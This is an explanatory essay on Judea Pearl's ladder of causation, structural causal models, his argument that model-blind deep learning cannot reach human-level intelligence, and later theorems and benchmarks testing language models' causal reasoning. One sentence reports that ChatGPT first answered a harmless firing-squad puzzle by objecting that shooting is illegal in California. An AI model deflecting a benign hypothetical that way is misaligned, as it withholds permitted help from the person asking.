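# Judea Pearl's argument that AI without causal reasoning cannot reach human-level intelligence

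## Pearl's work and the three levels of causal question

Judea Pearl is a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who developed much of the mathematics computers use to reason about uncertainty and cause and effect. In 2018 he argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks behind most of today's AI, only fits curves to data, and that a machine limited to curve fitting cannot reach human-level intelligence. His argument depends on ranking questions in three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The first level concerns what seeing one thing tells you about another, the second what would happen if someone intervened to change something, and the third what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Pearl holds that information from one level cannot answer questions at a higher one without further assumptions.

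Pearl was born in Tel Aviv in 1936 and trained as an engineer and physicist. *Judea Pearl*, a biographical sketch, lists an electrical engineering degree from the Technion in Haifa (1960), a master's in physics from Rutgers and a doctorate in electrical engineering from the Polytechnic Institute of Brooklyn (both 1965). He developed computer memories in industry, some of them superconducting, until semiconductor chips overtook that work. He joined UCLA in 1970. His early AI research dealt with search, the way a chess program looks ahead through possible moves. In a 2026 interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, he recalled proving that alpha-beta pruning, a standard method of skipping moves that cannot affect the choice, is optimal. He won the 2011 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for what the citation, on the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Judea Pearl* page, calls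 "a calculus for probabilistic and causal reasoning", of which he developed the probabilistic part first.

### Bayesian networks

At the end of the 1970s, much AI research went into expert systems. A programmer interviewed a doctor or a geologist for weeks, turned the answers into rules, and had a computer apply them. Pearl (2016), in *Engines of Evidence*, recalls that the rules combined badly. Adding new ones meant undoing old ones, and a change in hospital procedure could mean rewriting the system. Uncertainty made the rules even harder to combine. If travel in Asia raises the chance of malaria and a fever raises it too, logic provides no way to calculate the chance for a traveller with a fever.

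Probability theory offers a way to reason about uncertainty, but most researchers had dismissed it as computationally impractical. A full description of n yes-or-no variables needs a table of 2ⁿ probabilities, one for every combination of values. Ten variables need 1,024 entries, and thirty need more than a billion. Pearl noticed that people judge probabilities tolerably well when they cross a street, though they cannot be consulting tables of that size. He argued that they can do this because most facts have no bearing on most questions. For example, you know without calculating that the colour of your uncle's eyes is irrelevant to diagnosing your fever.

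A Bayesian network stores that knowledge of irrelevance as a graph. Put the variables in some order. Each variable then gets arrows from its "parents", the smallest set of earlier variables that, once you know their values, makes all the other earlier ones irrelevant to it. The probability of any complete combination is the product of small pieces, one per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

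The standard example comes from *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of Pearl's textbook *Causality* (2009). The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. With four seasons and four yes-or-no variables, a full probability table has 64 entries, 63 of them free because they must sum to one. The network needs only 17 numbers. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables. For thirty yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each, the network needs at most 240 numbers, while the full table needs about a billion.

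The graph can also represent a pattern that simple rules could not. Once you know the season, rain and sprinkler are independent. If you then find the pavement wet, they become dependent, because learning that it rained makes the sprinkler a less likely explanation. Messages between neighbouring variables spread new evidence through the network, and the resulting probabilities are the same as those the full table would give.

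### Why probability was not enough

This definition doesn't require arrows to run from cause to effect. In a network of only a disease and a fever, an arrow in either direction can represent the same probabilities. Yet the experts who built networks with Pearl always drew arrows from what they took to be the cause, and they gave poor judgments when he asked for the reverse. Networks with causal arrows were also easier to repair. If a manufacturer changes a car's fuel pump, only the part of the diagnostic network that describes the pump has to change. Pearl told The Peterman Post that these observations convinced him he had been wrong to believe that probability captured all of human reasoning.

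Atmospheric pressure moves a barometer's needle and also affects the weather, so rain is more likely when the reading is low. Pushing the needle down with your finger does not change the weather. Standard probability notation can express that rain is likely given a low reading, but it has no symbol to distinguish finding the needle low from pushing it down. Ordinary algebra has the same gap, since an equals sign works in both directions. F = ma can be rewritten as m = F/a, which could be misread to mean that pushing an object harder changes its mass. Pearl built his theory of causation by adding to algebra the assignment operation used in computer programs, which copies a value from one place to another and works in only one direction.

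### Structural causal models and the do-operator

The resulting object is a structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; the variables V that the model explains; one function for each variable in V; and a probability distribution over U. Each function assigns a value to its variable from its direct causes and some background factors:

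v ← f(direct causes of v, background factors of v)

In the barometer example, background factors determine pressure, pressure and instrument error determine the reading, and pressure and other conditions determine rain. The causal diagram has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here from pressure to the reading and from pressure to rain. All the randomness comes from the background factors, U, so fixing their values determines every other variable.

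The do-operator represents an action. Computing the effect of do(X = x) means replacing the assignment for X with the constant x, leaving every other assignment alone, and recomputing. Under do(reading = low), the barometer reading no longer depends on pressure, while the assignment for rain stays as it was. So P(rain | do(reading = low)) equals the ordinary chance of rain, although P(rain | reading = low) is higher.

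Leaving every other assignment alone assumes that real mechanisms can be changed one at a time. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts that they generally can, because in many systems, such as a carburettor, several relationships depend on the same physical part. Where she is right, deleting one assignment and keeping the rest gives the wrong prediction.

Counterfactuals need one step more than actions do, since they concern a case whose outcome you already know. Pearl's procedure runs as follows:

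1. Abduction: use what happened to infer the background factors, which changes P(u) to P(u | evidence).
2. Action: replace the assignment for the cause with the hypothetical value.
3. Prediction: recompute the outcome in the altered model, with the inferred background factors held in place.

The three levels follow from these definitions, which researchers still use, for example in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026). The table uses examples from Pearl's *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019).

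| Level | Expression | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One: association | P(y \| x), the chance of y given that you see x | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? |
| Two: intervention | P(y \| do(x)), the chance of y if someone sets X to x | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? |
| Three: counterfactual | P(yₓ \| x′, y′), the chance that Y would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ happened | Did the aspirin stop my headache? |

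### Seeing and doing

Two coins are enough to show the difference between level one and level two. In one model, X is a fair coin and Y copies it (X ← U, Y ← X, where U is the random flip). In the other, Y is the fair coin and X copies it (Y ← U, X ← Y). Both models produce two heads half the time and two tails half the time, so no amount of observation can reveal which coin does the copying. The models differ if we set X to heads by hand, writing heads as 1. If Y copies X, then Y also comes up heads, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1. If X copies Y, setting X only overrides the copy, so Y is still a fair coin and the probability is 0.5.

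In more realistic cases the gap can reverse a conclusion. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an example in which a quarter of patients have natural resistance to a disease. Every resistant patient who takes a certain drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the rest survive. Resistant patients usually have high blood pressure, a symptom that leads doctors to prescribe the drug. In the hospital's records, 74% of treated patients survived, against 32% of untreated ones, so someone reading them might well recommend the drug. Yet 25% of patients would survive if everyone had to take it, compared with 40% if nobody did. Treated patients do better in the records because doctors unknowingly give the drug mostly to resistant patients.

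A randomised trial would expose the mistake. The experimenter assigns treatment at random, which physically carries out the replacement that the do-operator describes, and so obtains level-two information directly.

### What a trial leaves open

Even then, we cannot answer level-three questions. Suppose that in a trial, half the treated patients recover, and so do half the untreated patients. Let X = 1 mean treatment and Y = 1 mean recovery, and let U, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, stand for everything unobserved about a patient. The treatment might do nothing, so that Y ← U. Or it might help half the patients and harm the other half, so that Y ← X xor U, where "xor" gives 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. In this second model, patients with U = 0 recover only if treated, and patients with U = 1 recover only if untreated.

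Both models predict 50% recovery in each arm, so no trial, however large, can distinguish between them. Would a particular patient who recovered after treatment have recovered without it?

In the no-effect model, recovery shows that U = 1. If X were 0, Y would still be 1, so the probability that the patient would have recovered without treatment is 1. In the mixed-effect model, recovery under treatment shows that U = 0. If X were 0, Y would be 0 xor 0, which is 0, so the probability that the patient would have recovered without treatment is 0. The same trial data are therefore compatible with opposite answers about the same patient. Pearl's 2009 chapter contains this example with deaths in place of recoveries, and he concludes from it that the calculation requires knowing the process that produced the data. Bareinboim and colleagues later proved that such gaps between the levels are the general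 rule.

The statistician Philip Dawid drew a different lesson from such cases. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) objected that nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under the treatment the patient did not get, or check the assumptions made about it, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He added a principle he called Jeffreys's Law, which says that if observation cannot distinguish two models, they should lead to the same inferences. The no-effect and mixed-effect models violate this principle because they give different answers about the individual patient. Dawid preferred to base treatment decisions on Bayesian decision theory, which uses the probable results of the available actions and doesn't require counterfactuals.

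In *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, Pearl (2000) answered that science is full of such claims. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been at a current that nobody applied, and physicists test the law without trouble. Pearl reads the claim that aspirin cured my last headache as a prediction that aspirin will help with the next one, which an experimenter can check by following the same people through several headaches. The trial works the same way if the condition recurs. Experimenters could give the treatment next time to the patients who recovered without it. All of them would recover again if the no-effect model is true, and none would if the mixed-effect model is. Pearl compared Dawid's restriction to banning division to avoid dividing by zero.

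This answer depends on each patient's background factors staying the same from one episode to the next. Pearl called that assumption testable in principle, but the original trial does not establish it.

Pearl later found a test that needs no second episode. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2021) imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die in each arm, either because the drug does nothing or because it saves 10% and kills another 10%. Suppose that among patients free to choose for themselves, everyone survives. Then the drug must affect some patients, because otherwise 10% would have died whatever they chose. Other combinations of data only narrow the range of answers, and the method assumes that a patient would respond the same way inside and outside the trial. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), Dawid and Stephen Senn called this way of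 choosing treatments "dangerously misguided" and expected its use to cause real harm.

Pearl's own example proves Dawid right that the trial alone cannot settle what would have happened to the patient. Dawid would leave that question out of treatment decisions, while Pearl would add data or knowledge of the mechanism until it could be answered. Their disagreement does not affect most of level two, which concerns interventions. In *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) accepted that Dawid's framework can handle interventions, though he thought it relied on unstated causal knowledge. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2022) replied that Pearl had misunderstood the proposal. Neither thinks that passive observation alone can reveal which coin copies the other, and that limit was all Pearl needed to begin his case against deep learning.

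## The argument of 2018 to 2021 that learning from data alone is not enough

Pearl made his case against deep learning in two papers on machine learning, a popular book, an essay and a short paper on the philosophy of learning, all published between 2018 and 2021. The argument has four steps:

1. Deep learning adjusts a function until it fits observed data. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), Pearl said that its achievements "amount to just curve fitting".
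2. Data of this kind cannot answer level-two or level-three questions unless someone adds causal assumptions. Pearl argues this most fully in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018).
3. Human-level intelligence needs answers to those questions. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference*, Pearl calls an understanding of cause and effect "necessary (though not sufficient)" for it.
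4. Therefore, as Pearl concludes in *Theoretical Impediments*, "human-level AI cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines". By model-blind he means learning that uses data without any model of the process that produced them.

### Curve fitting

A neural network is a long chain of calculations with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training compares the network's output with the data and changes the weights to reduce the error, much as a statistician adjusts a line to fit a set of points. Some researchers objected that this comparison is unfair, because engineers try to keep deep-learning systems from fitting their training data too closely and check the results on data they have held back. Pearl answered that it makes no difference what the system optimises, as long as it is a property of the observed data. For example, both models of the two coins in the previous section predict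 the same records, so they get the same score on any measure of fit, including fit to held-back data. In a Wall Street Journal article, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) wrote that machine-learning programs could not tell whether a crowing rooster makes the sun rise or the other way round.

Pearl did not apply this limit to prediction, diagnosis and recognition, where interventions and counterfactuals matter less.

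### Why human-level intelligence would need causal models

This step has the least mathematical support. Pearl notes that eagles took millions of years to evolve superb eyesight, while humans built eyeglasses and telescopes in about a thousand. He credits the difference to a mental model of the world that people can alter in imagination. *The Book of Why* (2018), a popular account that Pearl wrote with the science journalist Dana Mackenzie, uses a mammoth hunt as an example. A hunter who wonders about bringing nine people instead of eight can change that one number and re-estimate the chance of success, without rethinking the weather or the mammoth. Pearl and Mackenzie admit that they cannot prove this account of prehistory, though Pearl can prove that the levels differ.

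Even if humans rely on causal models, a machine might reach the same abilities in another way, so Pearl and Mackenzie judge a machine by the questions it can answer. In their "mini-Turing test", someone encodes a simple story in the machine, in any convenient form, and asks it causal questions about the story that a person could answer. The machine doesn't need vision or fluent language, and it doesn't have to discover the story itself.

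Their main example is a firing squad. A court orders an execution, a captain signals, soldiers A and B fire, and the prisoner dies. The soldiers fire only on the signal, and either shot is enough to kill. If you see A fire, you can conclude that B fired too. If A fires on his own initiative, the prisoner dies, but B probably does not shoot. If the prisoner is dead, you can conclude that he would have died even if A had refused, because B would still have fired. A reporter who attended hundreds of executions would record only cases in which all five events happened or none did, so the records would contain no example of A refusing an order. A computer with a causal diagram can answer all three questions because it can delete the arrow from the captain to A and recompute.

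One objection is that a machine could cheat by storing a list of every question with its answer. Pearl and Mackenzie reply that the list would be far too long. For example, with ten variables that each have two values, a question could be about the probability that one of them is 1. Each of the other nine can be unmentioned, seen at 0, seen at 1, set to 0 or set to 1. That gives 10 × 5⁹, or about 20 million questions, before counting counterfactuals. Pearl and Mackenzie put the number at roughly 30 million.

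A computer can easily store 20 million answers, so the reply depends on how fast the number of questions grows with the number of variables. Thirty variables give more than 10²¹ questions, and 113 give more than 10⁸⁰, a common estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. To pass the test on stories of that size, a machine must calculate its answers from something more compact than a list. Pearl and Mackenzie wrote that causal diagrams pass the test and that nobody knew of another model that did. But a neural network is also a compact way to calculate answers, and the number of questions does not show that training could not produce one that passes.

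### The seven tools

In *The Seven Tools*, Pearl describes what a machine could do with a causal model. Causal diagrams make assumptions visible, so people can criticise them and sometimes test them against data. The do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x), determines when observations are enough to predict the effect of an intervention. Other algorithms do the same for counterfactuals. Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The remaining tools adapt conclusions to new conditions, correct for systematically missing data, and search for causal diagrams consistent with the data.

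Adaptation to new conditions matters most for machine learning, because engineers rarely use a system in exactly the conditions they trained it in. Suppose a trial in one city finds that a drug cures 80% of patients without grey hair and 40% of patients with it. Hair colour itself has no effect, but it tracks age in that city, and older patients respond less well. A quarter of the patients there have grey hair, so the drug cures 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70% of them overall. In a second city, three quarters of patients have grey hair.

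If people in the second city are older, the right forecast is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. If they are no older but more of them dye their hair grey, the right forecast is still 70%. The trial results and the counts of grey hair are the same in both cases, so a machine that has only those numbers cannot choose between the forecasts. It can choose if it also has a causal diagram that shows whether the cities differ in what determines age or in what determines hair colour.

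Pearl concludes that associations alone cannot solve the general problem of adaptation. He also warns that his own method may produce large errors if the assumed diagram is wrong but fits the data as well as the true one.

### Opacity and the example of evolution

Pearl's essay *The Limitations of Opaque Learning Machines*, in the collection *Possible Minds* (2019), also criticises deep learning for being opaque. When a deep-learning system fails, its users cannot tell whether the fault lies in the program, the method or a change in the environment. Pearl grants that brains are opaque too and work marvellously. But human brains all work in much the same way, so people can instruct and correct one another in a shared language. He expects that people could not do this with a robot as opaque as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and that engineers would have to retrain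 it after every slight change in its task. He compares deep learning to Babylonian astronomy, which predicted the movements of the sky better than Greek astronomy did, but without a picture of what lay behind them. The Greeks had wild pictures, including a hemispherical Earth riding on a turtle's back. But Eratosthenes, a Greek, measured the Earth's circumference, and Pearl thinks this experiment would never have occurred to someone who only fitted data. Opacity is a different fault from lacking a causal model, however, because a network could contain a causal model that nobody knows how to read.

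Evolution produced human minds from nothing but the experience of earlier organisms, which seems to contradict the argument that learning from data alone is not enough. A large enough simulation might likewise start with something like an amoeba and end with an Einstein. In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl (2021) gives three reasons not to rely on this. First, evolution is too slow for problems such as COVID-19, where doctors had to act on sparse and unreliable data with the help of existing models of how epidemics spread. Second, knowledge has to be stored in a form that can answer the questions people will ask, and some forms cannot. Third, people think in terms of cause and effect, so a machine has to answer in those terms.

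These reasons support preferring one research strategy to another, which is a weaker claim than the impossibility Pearl argued for in 2018. He accepts that learning from experience alone may be a valid model of evolution, but calls it "a bad strategy for machine learning research". Accepting this about evolution is compatible with the 2018 claim, because organisms act on the world and survive or die depending on the results, so evolution doesn't rely on passive observation alone.

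### The causal hierarchy theorem

In 2020 Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard made the second step of the argument precise. Data at one level completely determine a higher level only if every structural causal model that matches the true model at the lower level also matches it at the higher one. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that the models for which this holds, at any level, have measure zero among all structural causal models. A line drawn across a square also has measure zero, since it contains infinitely many points but a dart thrown at random has no chance of landing on it.

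The theorem compares each model with every other possible model, so it limits a learner that assumes nothing about which of them is true. A single correct assumption can be enough to reach level two. If Z includes every common cause of X and Y and is not itself affected by X, then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values z of Z

and observation can supply everything on the right-hand side. In the earlier hospital example, suppose the records had included patients' natural resistance to the disease and nothing else had affected both prescription and survival. With a quarter of patients resistant, the formula gives 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 0% = 25% survival if everyone took the drug, and 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40% if nobody did. Both match the true effects, without a trial.

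Sometimes an assumption about the shape of the data can reveal which way a causal arrow points. Suppose Y is a multiple of X plus independent noise, and neither X nor the noise follows a bell curve. Adding independent quantities tends to produce something closer to a bell curve, so Y will look more like one than X does. Pearl lists this method, developed by Shohei Shimizu and colleagues, among his own tools. Neural networks also have assumptions built into their architecture and training, called inductive biases. The theorem doesn't rule out that some of these biases favour the right causal model, but it gives no reason to expect this.

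### Systems that act

Under the theorem, a system can also learn about interventions by making them. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, with rewards for good results, so its data include the effects of its own actions. Pearl's claim in *Theoretical Impediments* allowed for this, because it concerned interventions that were new to the machine, such as a ban on cigarettes. In Mackenzie's interview *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), Pearl placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". He said a chess program can find out that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but it can't infer anything about a third move it hasn't tried or predict the result of combining two actions.

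Pearl is right that trials of separate actions do not determine their combined effect. If two drugs each cure a disease when taken alone, a patient who takes both may recover or may not. Trials of each drug alone would give the same results in either case.

Pearl's claim about untried moves is too strong. Chess games soon reach positions that have never occurred before, and a program that could infer nothing about new moves would play badly. Networks generalise from similar positions well enough to beat any human. Pearl's formal point still holds, because the data do not guarantee that the generalisation is correct.

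Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, raised a related objection in emails that Pearl published with an earlier version of *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2020). Bengio accepted that a scientist with strong prior knowledge should combine it with data. But he wanted to know how babies and chimpanzees learn about cause and effect before anyone can explain it to them. He supposed that they learn from observations that include the results of their own or others' interventions, and wrote that "These observations are still data, just of a richer kind".

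Pearl answered that a baby and a chimpanzee exposed to the same stimuli will not reach the same understanding, because the baby is born with a richer template for organising them. He argued that causal modelling describes this template. Bengio agreed and said he would class the template as an inductive bias, so the two no longer disagreed about whether a learner needs some built-in structure.

Bengio had already joined others in trying to make networks learn more of that structure. Pearl's diagrams start with variables that a person has chosen, such as rain and a sprinkler, while a camera delivers only pixels. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Bernhard Schölkopf, Bengio and colleagues proposed training networks to discover suitable variables from such low-level data, along with the causal relations between them. Changes in the environment can help networks do this, because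 a change to one mechanism should leave most of the others unchanged. Pearl thought this approach had the order wrong, because it treated causal reasoning as a branch of machine learning. He wrote that finding a needle in a haystack is hard and "probably impossible if you haven't seen a needle before", so he wanted researchers to study causal models first and use them to guide the search.

### Theorems about agents and world models

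In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind cited Pearl's claim that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. They noted that some systems adapt to many tasks without anyone building a causal model into them, so they asked what must be true of any agent that adapts well, however it learned to do so.

Richens and Everitt studied an agent that sees part of its environment, makes one decision and receives a score. Its regret is the gap between its average score and the best possible average. The environment then changes through interventions that fix, shift or otherwise alter a variable regardless of the others, or through random mixtures of such interventions, and the agent knows which change has occurred. They proved that for almost all tasks of this kind, an agent with no regret under any of these changes must have learned the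 true causal model of everything that affects its score. An outsider could reconstruct that model from the agent's decisions alone.

The two coins show how the reconstruction works. Suppose the agent must guess whether coin Y shows heads. It knows that someone will turn Y to tails with probability q, and will otherwise set X to heads and leave Y alone. If Y copies X, the chance that Y shows heads is 1 − q, so the agent should guess heads until q reaches one half. If X copies Y, setting X does not affect Y, so the chance is (1 − q)/2 and the agent should guess tails as soon as q is above zero. The value of q at which the agent switches therefore reveals P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), which we could not have learned from any record of the flips.

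Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also proved a version of their result for agents with a small regret. The recovered model is then approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. They tested the method on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments. They also proved the converse, that an agent with a good enough causal model can adapt well.

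The main restriction is that the agent's decision cannot affect the part of the environment that determines its score. This holds for a system that classifies images but not for one that moves a robot. *General agents contain world models* (2025) removes the restriction for agents that see the full state of their environment and can pursue many different goals over several steps. From such an agent's choices, an observer can recover a model of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the agent's goals in steps, so goals four times as deep halve the error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and to less general ones.

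These theorems support Pearl's third step only up to level two, knowledge of what actions do. They imply that human-level intelligence requires this knowledge if it includes adapting to new conditions and pursuing varied goals, but they don't show that it requires counterfactuals. The models recovered in the theorems predict the results of interventions. As the trial example in the previous section showed, two models can make the same predictions for every intervention but give different answers about what would have happened to a particular patient. The term "world model" is also not a synonym for Pearl's structural causal model. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers apply the term to anything from video generators to learned simulators.

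The theorems also support his second step, since an agent that cannot work out the relevant causal relations from its training data cannot adapt reliably. But they weaken his conclusion. An agent that contains a causal model is no longer model-blind, so Pearl's 2018 sentence remains true only because of how he defined "model-blind". In 2021 he still described the second ingredient of learning as "man-made models of how data are generated", but the theorems don't require a person to make the model. Richens and Everitt speculate that training a system across many different environments gives it an incentive to learn one. However, their proof starts with an agent that already adapts well and leaves open which kinds of training can produce it.

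## Language models: what Pearl revised and what tests have found

In September 2023 Mackenzie asked Pearl whether AI programs were still stuck at level one, and Pearl said that this had changed. He had put the firing-squad questions from *The Book of Why* to ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. After some prompting, it answered the level-three question correctly. Pearl said that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore", because the training data are text, which may contain information about levels two and three. By 2026 he was saying that language models do not violate the ladder at all, though he gave nearly the same explanation as before.

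### The firing-squad question

Written as a structural causal model, with 1 for "happened" and 0 for "did not happen", the firing-squad story from the previous section looks like this:

order ← U
signal ← order
A ← signal
B ← signal
death ← A or B

The prisoner is dead, and we can use Pearl's three steps to work out whether he would be alive if A had refused to shoot. In the first step, abduction, we infer from his death that someone fired, so there was a signal and an order, and U must be 1. In the second, action, we replace A's assignment with 0. In the third, prediction, the signal is still 1, so B fires and death ← 0 or 1, which is 1, meaning the prisoner would still be dead.

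ChatGPT took longer to answer correctly. In *Judea Pearl on the Future of AI*, an interview published by the software company causaLens, Pearl recalls that ChatGPT first told him it was illegal to shoot in California. He replied that he didn't care about legality and kept prompting. It later answered that the prisoner "could still have been killed by soldier 2". Finally, it answered that soldier 2 would have fired on the same signal, so the prisoner would still be dead. Pearl graded this answer A+. It included "overdetermination", the philosophers' term for an effect with more than one sufficient cause.

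This is weak evidence that ChatGPT could reason about causes in general. Pearl said in the Causal Bandits Podcast episode *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, recorded in 2024, that he had to keep repeating assumptions that already followed from the story, so his prompts supplied some of the reasoning. The puzzle had also been in print since 2018, and he suspected that the answer came from philosophy papers. He told Mackenzie that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own. He said he would have to prompt it again from scratch if he asked about inoculations in a problem with the same causal structure, but he gave no test results for that claim.

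### Why text makes a difference

No one can tell from a record of flips which of the two coins copies the other, but a program can learn it from the sentence "Y copies X." That program has not moved from level one to level two, because whoever wrote the sentence already had level-two knowledge.

In 2018, Pearl and Mackenzie wrote that deep-learning systems would never answer questions about interventions "as long as they use only rung-one data" and have no causal model. Language models do not meet that condition, so the 2018 argument does not rule out their answering such questions. Pearl therefore conceded too much in 2023 when he said that the restrictions no longer held. The causal hierarchy theorem was unaffected. His mistake was to assume that deep learning would keep using only rung-one data.

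His 2026 statement is more accurate. He told The Peterman Post that language models "do not violate the restriction of the ladder", because they summarise world models that doctors, scientists and others have already written down. He added that nobody has yet worked out how they do this. In 2024 he had called the result a "salad of rumors".

Some philosophers think Pearl was wrong about more than this. In *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, Wu and Yu (2025) argued that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, disproved his critique of AI, though not the usefulness of his causal theory. They reasoned that training picks up correlations between pieces of text, which is level-one knowledge, yet GPT-4 answers questions at levels two and three. But correlations between words are different from correlations between the things the words describe. A model that learns to predict "mosquitoes"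 after "malaria is spread by" has learned a level-one fact about sentences, while the sentence states a causal fact about malaria. Wu and Yu also attribute GPT-4's success to causal knowledge in the texts, as Pearl does. They are right that his practical forecast failed, since programs trained this way have answered questions above level one.

Pearl's own methods rely on causal knowledge from people, so a language model's reliance on it cannot be a fault in itself. He told The Peterman Post that he needs no experiment to know that a rooster's crow does not make the sun rise, and that he is happy to put such a judgment into a causal diagram and defend it. He describes a language model as averaging an enormous number of judgments from the internet, including foolish ones, and expects it to struggle where nobody has yet made the judgments.

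In 2018 Pearl also argued that a machine could not fake causal understanding with a stored list of answers, because the list would be too long. In 2026 he said that language models get around this problem because they "steal from the Internet". That works only where people have already written down the answers or something close to them. No website lists the answers to the millions of possible questions about a newly invented story with ten variables, so a model that answers them reliably must be calculating.

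Pearl's view of language models softened between the two interviews. In 2023 he complained that ChatGPT had slowed progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by drawing resources away from "the correct way of doing AI". In 2026 he called language models very useful and included them in his own plan for AGI, though he still doubted that they could reach it alone. A revised edition of Pearl and Mackenzie's book went on sale in October 2026 with a new preface and a summary of recent advances. Its publisher describes causal models as "a blueprint for causal AI", which is also Pearl's name for his plan.

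### Early tests on familiar material

The first tests consisted mostly of written questions. Wu and Yu report that in a 2023 study by Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, models such as GPT-4 scored 97% at judging causal relations between pairs of variables, 92% on counterfactual questions, and 86% at identifying necessary and sufficient causes in short scenarios. Matej Zečević and colleagues objected the same year that such models may be "causal parrots" that repeat causal facts from their training text.

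One way to check whether a language model is only repeating what it has read is to remove the familiar facts. Zhijing Jin, Bernhard Schölkopf and others built CLadder, which generates small stories with known answers at all three levels. Alex Molak, host of the Causal Bandits Podcast, told Pearl that language models do much worse when a problem uses bare variable names instead of everyday objects. He added that people have the same difficulty, so a lower score does not by itself prove that a model is only repeating.

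### Tests in which models run their own experiments

Pearl told The Peterman Post that a proper test would be to give the system raw, uninterpreted data on patients, smoking and cancer, let it run some experiments, and see whether it can work as an automated scientist. He thinks today's language models would fail without access to internet articles.

He had already said that such a scientist would have to change its theory one piece at a time, which he calls a local perturbation, and choose an experiment to test each change. His example is malaria, which people once blamed on bad air from swamps. A scientist might ask what lies between the swamp and the illness, suspect mosquitoes, and test whether a mosquito net protects travellers better than an air mask. In 2023 he said no machine could yet do this.

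*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in a similar position. In each round, a hidden, randomly drawn structural causal model determines the properties of imaginary crystals and their resonant frequencies. The language model receives records of earlier measurements. It can then adjust one crystal and see what changes, and it must predict the frequency of a second crystal that follows the same equations. At each step it also writes down its current causal diagram, which the researchers score separately from the prediction.

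OpenAI's GPT-5.2-high, using only the earlier records, predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of rounds in systems of six variables. Its diagrams were much worse, with an F1 score of 0.471. F1 combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows the model found, and a perfect score is 1. In a different set of systems, *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) found that random guesses without data scored about 17% to 24% on a similar measure.

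Pearl's theory predicts this gap. The second crystal's other properties are visible, so predicting its frequency is a level-one task that curve fitting can solve. Neither a machine nor a person can generally determine the direction of every arrow from past records. When GPT-5.2-high could combine the records with its own interventions, its F1 score rose to 0.80, although its accuracy fell to 80%. Interventions without records worked poorly even for strong models, because there were too many possible diagrams to test.

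The models often failed because they stopped too early. Both successful and failed runs left about half of the permitted interventions unused, but the failed runs ended with hypotheses that contradicted the model's own data. Explicitly checking the hypothesis once raised accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%. So these models revise a causal theory piece by piece, as Pearl requires, but unreliably. Larger systems were also harder, and GPT-5.2-high's accuracy fell to 64% with seven variables.

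Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Causal Discovery Bench*, with 13 models from five companies and 6,727 rounds. Each model studied a simulated population in which some variables affect an outcome, Y. The variable names were random strings, so a model could not use them to infer what causes what. Observations used up part of a fixed budget, and experiments used up more. Before the budget ran out, the model had to identify which variables affect Y directly and estimate the size of each effect.

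Indirect causes make this difficult. Suppose A affects B, and B affects Y. Changing A then changes Y, so a simple experiment makes A look like a direct cause. To find out, the model must hold B at the same value in both groups and compare two averages:

E[Y | do(A = 1, B = 0)] and E[Y | do(A = 0, B = 0)]

If A works only through B, the averages are equal. Liu and colleagues call this a controlled experiment, and the models rarely ran one. In the linear systems below, each effect is proportional to its cause, while in the nonlinear ones, the effects on Y can follow a curve.

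| Result | Linear systems | Nonlinear systems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct causal structure, smallest budget | 17% | 10% |
| Correct causal structure, budget 125 times larger | 78% | 73% |
| Rounds with a controlled experiment, largest budget | 15% | 53% |
| Share of classified errors that arose in experimental design | 94.4% | 84.5% |

In the linear systems, the models used larger budgets mainly to test more variables rather than to test them better. Changing one variable at a time still gives the right answer when the causes do not act through one another, which helps explain how the models scored 78% with so few controlled experiments.

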